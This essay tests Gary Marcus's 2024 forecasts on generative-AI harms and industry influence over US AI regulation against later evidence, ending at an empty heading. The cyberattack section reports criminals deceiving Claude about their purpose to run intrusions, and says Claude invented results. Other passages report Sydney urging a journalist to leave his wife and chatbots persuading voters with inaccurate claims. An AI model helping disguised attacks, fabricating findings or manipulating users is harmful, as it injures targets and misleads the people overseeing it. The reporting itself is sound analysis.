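# Gary Marcus's Taming Silicon Valley (2024): its forecasts on AI harms and regulation, and how they held up

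## What the book argues and predicts

*Taming Silicon Valley*, by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is about the harms of generative AI and the laws that might limit them. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code from a prompt. MIT Press published the book in September 2024, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a race among technology firms to sell similar products. Marcus argues that these firms rushed an unreliable technology to market, that the public bears the harm, and that only binding rules, won through public pressure, will change this.

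Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded the machine learning company Geometric Intelligence and later sold it to Uber. In May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and urged the senators to consider a federal agency for AI.

The book has three parts and an epilogue. Part I covers the technology and its dangers, and Part II covers money, rhetoric and lobbying. Part III contains eleven demands, aimed mainly at the US government. The epilogue discusses what ordinary citizens can do.

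### Four problems and how they connect

Marcus starts from four problems. The first is that generative AI does not distinguish truth from falsehood. He calls it "frequently wrong, and never in doubt", and thinks it is right just often enough for people to stop checking. The other three are that companies talk about responsible AI without practising it, that they oversell their products, and that the United States is drifting towards an "AI oligarchy" in which a few unelected executives make decisions for everyone. His example is Meta's decision, made in an internal discussion, to release its Llama 2 model for anyone to download and use.

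Marcus bases his charge of unreliability on how large language models work. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from a vast body of text and use them to produce a likely continuation of a prompt. Marcus argues that this only approximates understanding, so the models fail when a problem differs from the examples they learned from. He told the journalist Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, about a chatbot asked to solve a simplified version of an old puzzle, in which a man and a woman with a boat need to cross a river. The chatbot had the man row over, leave the boat, swim back, somehow recover the boat and then fetch the woman. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter solved it by putting both people in the boat.

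Marcus's main example of corporate conduct is how Microsoft handled two chatbots. In 2016 it shut down Tay less than a day after release because the chatbot had begun repeating Nazi slogans. In February 2023 its chatbot Sydney told a New York Times writer that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft made small changes and kept Sydney running. Marcus blames the commercial success of ChatGPT for the difference. He adds that Google, which had kept its chatbot in-house for years over doubts about its reliability, then joined the race.

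The four problems form a chain. Overselling brings in investment, investment brings political influence, and that influence prevents binding rules. Without rules, companies have little reason to fix the product or pay for the harm it does. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and Marcus compares it to the chemicals that factories once dumped into rivers.

### The twelve immediate threats

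The third chapter turns the general complaint into particular dangers. Marcus names twelve, given here with illustrations drawn largely from his introduction and interviews:

1. Disinformation: people spread false content on purpose, above all to sway elections.
2. Market manipulation: fake voices and rumours move share prices.
3. Accidental misinformation: chatbots state falsehoods that nobody intended.
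4. Defamation: chatbots invent damaging claims, such as a false harassment accusation against a law professor.
5. Nonconsensual deepfakes: AI-made images or recordings show real people, often in pornography, doing things they never did.
6. Accelerating crime: a criminal clones a relative's voice to fake a kidnapping and demand a ransom.
7. Cybersecurity and bioweapons: attackers use AI to break into computers or to help design pathogens.
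8. Bias and discrimination: AI that screens job applicants repeats the patterns of past hiring.
9. Privacy and data leaks: companies collect, and sometimes expose, what users type.
10. Intellectual property taken without consent: developers train models on the work of writers and artists without paying them.
11. Over-reliance on unreliable systems: people trust AI with tasks it cannot do dependably.
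12. Environmental costs: training and running the models consumes energy and water.

The list of twelve does not include human extinction. Marcus doubts that AI will cause it, in a passage that eWeek's *Marcus Urges GenAI Boycott Over Harms* quotes, and he suspects that companies talk about doom to draw attention away from present harms. His introduction does mention chaos in electrical grids and accidental war as worst cases. It also discusses job losses at length, though the list omits them.

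### From warnings to checkable statements

Most of these warnings predict what will happen unless somebody acts. Marcus writes that "unless we stand up as a society", generative AI will make every harm of social media worse. Fair elections "may become a thing of the past", and automated disinformation "may destroy what remains of democracy". He gives no dates or probabilities for these predictions.

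A forecast of that kind is hard to get wrong, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. The condition also makes it hard to test. If legislators act and the harm stays small, Marcus can credit the legislation, while a critic can reply that there was never much danger. Marcus makes one firmer forecast in the introduction, where he calls it "a safe bet" that AI-generated propaganda will influence many of the 2024 elections "in one way or another". This forecast has a date, but "in one way or another" is so broad that swaying a handful of voters would be enough to fulfill it.

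Marcus's main forecasts are too vague to test as written, so the versions below are more precise. They stay close to what he evidently meant, and each comes with a result that would count against it.

| Subject | Statement to check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | AI-made falsehoods measurably change votes or beliefs | Such falsehoods are common, but researchers find little effect |
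| Fraud | AI helps criminals steal more than they otherwise would | Losses stay flat, or rise for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Concentration of power | A few companies gain a growing say over decisions that affect the public | New rivals or governments take that influence away |
| Capture of policy | AI rules come to serve the industry instead of the public | Strict rules pass against the industry's wishes and survive |
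| Failure of self-regulation | Companies weaken or drop their own safety rules when these become costly | Companies keep them under commercial pressure |

The fourth outcome is usually called regulatory capture. The fifth involves self-regulation, in which companies write their own safety rules and no outside body can enforce them.

For the first two rows, it is also hard to show that AI caused a harm and was not merely present. Marcus notes that the leading candidate in Slovakia's 2023 election lost after a fake audio recording circulated, and that the result "may have turned" on it, but the order of events alone cannot show whether the recording changed the result. Some forecasts can be judged to have held, partly held or failed, while others will remain untestable because the wording or the evidence does not allow a verdict.

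### How scoring can mislead

Marcus publishes yearly predictions in his newsletter and grades them himself. Looking back on 2025, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct. That count may well be fair, but it is weak evidence of foresight because of what he predicted.

At least nine of the high-confidence items that Marcus published in January 2025 predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or light US regulation. Three of them, on unreliability, hallucinations (false claims that chatbots state confidently) and errors of reasoning, concern much the same weakness, so one success is counted three times. Another was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year, which few people disputed. Some items were riskier. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would surpass any single human by about the end of 2025,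 and Marcus correctly predicted that it would not. But several bolder guesses were listed under "medium confidence", which the tally of sixteen excludes, including that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025. A year later Marcus was still waiting for the fall and allowed that valuations might rise first.

Marcus's earlier list had seven predictions for 2024, all of which he judged "pretty much right on the money". Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, proposed a stricter test. He wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better.

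Marcus predicted "no massive advance" in 2024, adding in brackets that there would be no GPT-5, or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not appear that year, which supports his prediction, even though a prediction market in January 2024 had put the chance that it would at 76%. But OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, reasoning models that work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They did far better than earlier models on tests of mathematics, science and programming, which supports the inverted prediction, that 2024 did see a massive advance. Habryka judged Marcus's prediction false. Marcus objected that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, against the common expectation, and deserved credit when it did not arrive.

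Both have a point, since Marcus was right about the product but wrong about the progress it stood for. Habryka gave the whole list 3.25 points out of seven and thought that four, or at a stretch five, would be defensible. Marcus called the exercise uncharitable. They disagree this much mostly because of how the seven predictions are worded. "Modest lasting corporate adoption", for instance, can refer to how many firms use AI or to how many will still be using it in five years.

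### The premise: unreliable and overhyped

The book also makes several technical and business forecasts, which test a premise behind much of the rest: that generative AI is a weak product with strong marketing. Marcus (2024), in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, an excerpt published in Fortune, guessed that OpenAI, then valued at $86 billion, would someday look like "the WeWork moment of AI". WeWork was an office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 would be significantly late or would disappoint, that companies would struggle to put such models into extensive daily use, and that thin margins would leave profits too small to justify that valuation.

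The GPT-5 forecast held. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, long after most forecasters had expected it, and Marcus found it underwhelming and still prone to hallucination. The forecast could come true in two ways, though, and the delay alone was enough to fulfill it.

The financial record is mixed. In January 2025 Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another large round, and it had just raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. That is more than half of an earlier valuation that Marcus had considered a dramatic overestimate. The losses are also large. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next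 Web, November 2026) put the third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion.

The forecast of thin profits has held, since there are no profits. The forecast about daily use looks poor because revenue almost tripled in a year, although Marcus could fairly say in 2024 that many corporate trials had led nowhere. The WeWork comparison remains untestable because its only deadline was "someday". A company with OpenAI's losses could still fail, but it would do so with a product that a great many people pay for, which differs from the failure Marcus described.

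The technical half of the premise has held up less well. Marcus acknowledged that the technology had some successes, and named computer programming as probably the biggest so far. But he thought a full solution to artificial intelligence was years or perhaps decades off, and he told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). These systems may still have other limits, but the results make it hard to maintain that they cannot reason about anything new.

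Marcus's position is stronger on reliability than on peak ability. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, can discard failed attempts, and can have a proof checked mechanically. Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, confirmed one of the two optimization results. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose or a court case usually has one answer and no checker. Calling AI "overhyped" was therefore largely wrong as a forecast of what it would be able to do, but "unreliable" described a real defect that more capability does not automatically remove.

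The twelve threats depend on this premise in different ways. Accidental misinformation and defamation by chatbots follow directly from unreliability and should shrink as the systems improve. Over-reliance is less straightforward because people check a system less when it is nearly always right, so a rare mistake may do more damage. Intellectual property, privacy and environmental harms depend mainly on how companies gather data and how widely people use the products.

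Disinformation, market manipulation, deepfakes, fraud, cyberattacks and bioweapons, by contrast, become more dangerous if AI is better than Marcus thought, though they never required it to be reliable. For his Senate appearance, Marcus had a friend use ChatGPT to write a story about space aliens conspiring with Congress, with invented officials and invented quotations from Elon Musk. It took a few minutes. Propagandists don't need a tool that tells the truth, so the book's two main claims, that the technology is poor and that it is dangerous, are less contradictory than they first appear. Concentration of power also becomes a greater risk if AI is better than Marcus thought, because a product that works gives its owners a firmer hold than hype does. Better AI would also remove some of the support for the book's one reassurance, that talk of imminent catastrophe is mostly marketing.

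### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book and had more doubts about its remedies than its diagnosis. In a starred 2024 review, Kirkus Reviews praised an "important contribution to a crucial debate" but found some of the proposals "more hopeful than realistic". Publishers Weekly called the book "shrewd and levelheaded" and preferred its argument for a universal basic income to its "usual calls" for privacy and for paying artists. The New Yorker named it one of the best books of 2024, according to its distributor, Penguin Random House. Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, called it a "short but mighty broadside" and shared most of its alarm. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, thought that Marcus had overlooked how little most people care about privacy or copyright, and that new rules would end up serving the powerful. The most hostile review was *AI in the Crosshairs*, written for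 The Washington Free Beacon by Michael M. Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rosen accused Marcus of one-sided and unsupported assertions, and objected in particular that he had offered little evidence that AI-made disinformation does more harm than the kind people have always produced.

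## Disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks since the book

Rosen's complaint about missing evidence is easier to judge now than in 2024, because researchers have since studied how campaigns and propagandists used generative AI in many elections, including the US midterms of November 2026. Marcus's forecast about disinformation depends on a series of steps: AI makes false content cheaper to produce, so there is more of it, more people see it, some of them change their beliefs, and eventually votes change. Any of these steps can fail, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

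### Cheaper fakes, and more of them

The cost of making a fake has fallen. In January 2024 New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. But the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

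But high costs had not been holding propagandists back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every use of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive, such as a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Four were financial scams, and the other 35 were attempts to mislead voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

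AI fakes were also a small part of the false content circulating that year. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, appeared seven times as often in the US election as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. WIRED's database surely misses cases, but a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has only 133 entries.

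The lull in 2024 was partly due to caution. A November 2025 study, cited in a later PolitiFact article, found that campaigns avoided generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public. By 2026 that caution had largely gone, at least among Republicans. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) listed 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 220 by 11 October, and less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign. Final spending on them for the midterms was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

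These totals are minimums because the Wesleyan researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. They also include ads that deceive nobody, such as those that use an AI-made handshake instead of stock footage. By contrast, an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. More than 70% of the ads had no disclosure that they contained AI. No federal rule required one, and The Express Tribune (2026) described state laws as a largely untested patchwork.

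Chatbots also spread disinformation by repeating falsehoods they find elsewhere. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2025 ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's prompts include leading questions and requests a propagandist might make, so ordinary users should see a lower rate of false claims.

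The results on elections are better. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a test by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which most chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had produced themselves.

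### Reaching an audience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of an influence campaign is getting people to see it, and that AI does little to make this easier. The midterms support their argument, since campaigns could make a fake for almost nothing but still paid $187 million to put AI ads in front of voters. In the book, Marcus ridicules Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for claiming in 2022 that language models would not help people create or distribute misinformation. LeCun was wrong about creating it, but the 2024 record on distribution is closer to his view than to Marcus's.

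An Alan Turing Institute study, reported by VICE, found just 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content in the 2024 European elections, seen mainly by people who already shared the views expressed. The two big false stories late in that year's US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, spread with little use of AI.

Some disinformation operations have got around the problem of distribution by placing their stories with real publishers. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in 2026. It used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets.

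Few people use chatbots for political information yet. A Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite found that 8% of US adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about voting, and 5 to 8% of the answers were wrong, about one adult in 200 would have been misinformed. Fewer people than that can decide a close race, but random errors about polling places don't all favour the same candidate.

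### Changing beliefs and votes

The strongest evidence for Marcus's side was published more than a year after the book and came from experiments with political chatbots. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned about 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Nature, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for campaign ads in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

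In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 different models. Extra training for persuasion increased the chatbots' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The chatbots persuaded mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

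In experiments, AI can change political beliefs, sometimes with false claims, and the effect is not trivial. It is unclear whether this happens elsewhere, because the participants had agreed to hold a political conversation and were paid for it, whereas a campaign has to persuade people to start one. Bode and Groome describe research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, which found that most people who consult a chatbot about politics want a plain fact, such as the date of an election. The experiments also tested dialogue, so they give little support to the fear of deepfakes in particular.

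Nobody has shown that AI changed the result of an election. After the midterms, Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his race. Republican groups were behind about 90% of the AI ads, and their party suffered heavy losses. That is good evidence that the ads did not decide the midterms in their sponsors' favour, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the losses might have been worse without them. To find out whether the ads had an effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

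Fakes can also do damage when nobody believes them. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything. A politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt most of the alarm about election deepfakes, accept that this danger is real. It is very hard to measure because the harm lies in people failing to believe true things.

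By the test set out earlier, the forecast has so far failed on the point that mattered most to Marcus, the effect on elections. AI-made political content is now common in the United States, but the effect he feared has not appeared. The claim that AI can change beliefs has held, but only in experiments.

### Rosen's objection and Marcus's second argument

Marcus calls generative AI systems "the machine guns (or nukes) of disinformation" because they make it faster, cheaper and more polished. Rosen complained in The Washington Free Beacon that Marcus had not shown AI disinformation to be worse than older distortions, such as the suppression of a story about a laptop belonging to President Biden's son Hunter.

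Rosen was right on the evidence of 2024, and the count of cheap fakes strongly supports him. His objection is weaker against chatbots, because the Nature experiment made the comparison with older methods that he found missing from the book, and the chatbot did better than the ads. Rosen also compares one fake with one older distortion, while the machine-gun image is about quantity. Many weak fakes could still do harm together, but Marcus had little evidence of that harm in 2024.

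In January 2025, less than four months after the book's publication, Marcus wrote that AI-generated misinformation had become widespread, as he had warned, but that its effects had so far been "less than I feared", though he remained concerned.

A year later he and 21 co-authors published a new version of the argument in Science, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn there of large groups of AI-run accounts that act together. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst explain the mechanism in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think. One operator with thousands of convincing false identities can join communities, pick up their slang, build trust and test which messages work, until a fringe opinion looks common.

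This is a better argument than the one in the book because it deals with distribution. The accounts in a swarm would follow one another and spread one another's posts, which removes the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan identified. Marcus and his co-authors can point to real networks, such as the 968 X accounts impersonating Americans that the US Justice Department disrupted in July 2024. They have less evidence of persuasion, and they acknowledge that researchers found it hard to detect any direct effect of earlier botnets, including Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. The argument may also be harder to refute than the book's, since a successful swarm would look like ordinary public opinion.

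### Fraud

A fraudster can succeed by deceiving one employee with access to a company's bank account, so the difficulty of reaching a mass audience, which limits political disinformation, hardly matters for fraud. The forecast about fraud is that AI will make impersonation cheaper and more convincing, and that criminals will therefore steal more.

There is good evidence that impersonation has become easier. Ferrara points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that cloning a voice or forging a document once took specialist skill, and gaining a victim's trust took hours. Software can now do all of this, including holding the conversation with the victim.

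Ferrara also describes the best-known case of a more convincing attempt. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, then joined a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Fraudsters had fabricated the colleagues from publicly available video and voice recordings. The employee sent them about $25 million, according to heise's *AI as a black swan*, and the British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Police said the employee had been suspicious of the first message until the video call reassured them, which makes it unusually clear that AI caused the loss.

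National figures are much harder to interpret. Victims of internet crime reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024 and just under $21 billion in 2025. In 2025, the FBI recorded about 22,000 complaints that involved AI (about 2% of roughly a million), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average.

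The 4% figure could be far too low. The FBI depends on what victims report, and someone fooled by a cloned voice may never learn it was cloned. Companies often keep such losses private, which is why Ferrara treats the known cases as a lower bound. But the figure could also overstate what AI caused. A complaint may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment, and some victims would have lost their money to a scam call that didn't use AI.

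The longer trend doesn't show how much generative AI has contributed to fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion to $10.3 billion, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. They doubled over the next three years, which was a larger increase in dollars but a slower rate of growth. Something other than generative AI was therefore already driving fraud upwards, and it probably still is. Losses grew by a little over $4 billion between 2024 and 2025, and even if every dollar in the FBI's AI category were new, it would explain only about a fifth of that growth.

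Data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fit Marcus's account a little better. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports barely changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing fraud attempts would produce that pattern, but so would faster payment methods or a shift towards investment scams. Marcus's forecast about fraud has partly held, because AI does help criminals steal, but nobody knows how much of the total loss it accounts for.

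### Sexual deepfakes

The cause of harm is clear with sexual deepfakes, because the image itself humiliates the person shown, even if every viewer knows it is fake. In his 2024 interview with Hendrix, Marcus complained that teenage girls were being harassed with "nudify" software, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and doubted that the law protected the girls at all.

Sexualised deepfakes became more common, as Marcus had warned. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to digitally undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

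This is also the area where US legislators acted fastest. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Grok episode happened after the signing but before the removal rule took effect, so it doesn't show whether that rule works. The forecast held, and the law that followed deals mainly with images after someone has published them.

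### The cyberattack forecast

In January 2025 Marcus wrote that a large cyberattack in which generative AI "plays an important causal role" might well occur that year. He marked the forecast as low confidence. According to heise's summary, he expected criminals to use AI for deceptive messages and deepfakes, and to trick companies' chatbots into misbehaving. He also thought programmers would introduce security holes by failing to check AI-written code.

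In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Some security researchers thought the company had exaggerated how independently Claude had worked. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to take a large amount of data from Mexican government agencies. In July OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

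The forecast partly held for 2025. AI played an important causal role, and the attribution here is fairly strong because the developer could see what its model had been asked to do. It is debatable whether a campaign with 30 targets and a few successes counts as "large-scale", and it caused no widespread disruption. Still, this was one of the riskier forecasts on Marcus's list, and it came closer to being right than his low confidence suggested.

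The attacks depended more on AI's capabilities than on the defects Marcus usually stresses. The attackers exploited one weakness he had named by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work, but they wanted a model that could carry out long technical tasks with little help. Claude's unreliability hindered them. Anthropic noted that it sometimes overstated its findings or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work.

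## Company power and influence over AI law

Laws could limit many of these harms, but the United States has passed few, which Marcus attributes partly to the power of AI companies. In the Fortune excerpt, he argues that the mere prospect of enormous AI profits gives companies this power, because no government wants to damage a future source of wealth. He told Hendrix that OpenAI had gained its influence on a "promissory note".

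Companies give officials further reasons to wait. They warn that China will win the race if America slows down. They also talk about AI that could kill everyone, which distracts from present harms and makes their products sound more powerful. At the same time, they play those harms down. In May 2023 Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, argued against regulating AI until it had done someone at least a thousand dollars' worth of damage. The claims that AI might end the world and that it has hurt nobody are hard to reconcile, but both help to postpone rules on the harms Marcus lists.

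According to Lessonist's summary, *Taming Silicon Valley by Gary F. Marcus* (2025), the book's chapter on government policy reports that 450 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, and that technology firms had 84 meetings with European Commission leaders while public interest groups had 12. People also move between government and industry. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, became a senior executive at Meta, and Cédric O, a former French minister, joined an AI start-up and nearly stopped the EU's AI rules.

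In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, Marcus describes two meetings in 2023, one at the White House and one that Senator Chuck Schumer held behind closed doors. Technology executives dominated both, and independent scientists were almost absent. But access alone doesn't amount to regulatory capture. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argues that shutting out the people who build AI would produce "ignorant policy". To show capture, Marcus needs evidence that company influence is the reason for rules that favour the industry, since a government may also choose light rules because it believes in them.

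In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for the industry's methods of regulatory capture and found 249 instances, including lobbying and evasion of existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These justifications fit what Marcus wrote about profits and China. The researchers did not measure how far capture occurs, so their count doesn't show that the arguments work.

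Talk of doom got governments' attention in 2023, often at the expense of present harms, as the AI Now Institute also argues. By February 2025 the US government had lost interest in it. Marcus reports in *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley* that, at that month's Paris summit, the Trump administration refused to sign any statement that mentioned existential risks. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech there. Marcus thought the speech confirmed his book, and it did support his forecast of light regulation. But it also suggests that light regulation didn't depend on talk of doom, since the administration opposed strict rules while rejecting such talk.

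### The fight over state laws

With Congress doing little, states began to write their own AI laws. The industry's main aim became preemption, a federal measure that blocks or overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

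That margin makes the defeat look more certain than it was, because the companies came fairly close to getting a shorter moratorium. The law blog Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Even so, one leading critic, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, had agreed to a compromise that would have halved the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. Almost the whole Senate voted against the measure only after that deal collapsed during the final session.

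Republican leaders tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. NOTUS, a Washington news site, attributes both failures to opposition from both parties.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state regulation, which overstates its effect, because a president cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has made that argument against every federal preemption move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy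 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

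In one year, the proposed suspension had shrunk from ten years to three and had conditions attached. The industry had great influence over the White House but could not get its main request through Congress. It still benefits from deadlock, because Congress doesn't impose any duties on AI companies by rejecting a bill that would help them.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to change who sat in Congress by giving to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

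The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

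Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Across all races up to that point, the committees that favoured regulation had outspent the other side by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

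After the primaries, the committees became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

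Some Republicans with AI money behind them would have lost anyway, because Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The often-quoted total of $250 million combines AI and cryptocurrency money. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto groups had supplied $170 million of it, and that the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

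A super PAC can influence legislators without spending in their races, if they fear it will spend against them next time. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress rests on this fear, and that their defeats have weakened it. The same probably applies to AI groups. But money given to a candidate in a safe seat can still buy goodwill, and lobbying continues between elections. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in a single year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Energy Daily.

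### Control without published rules

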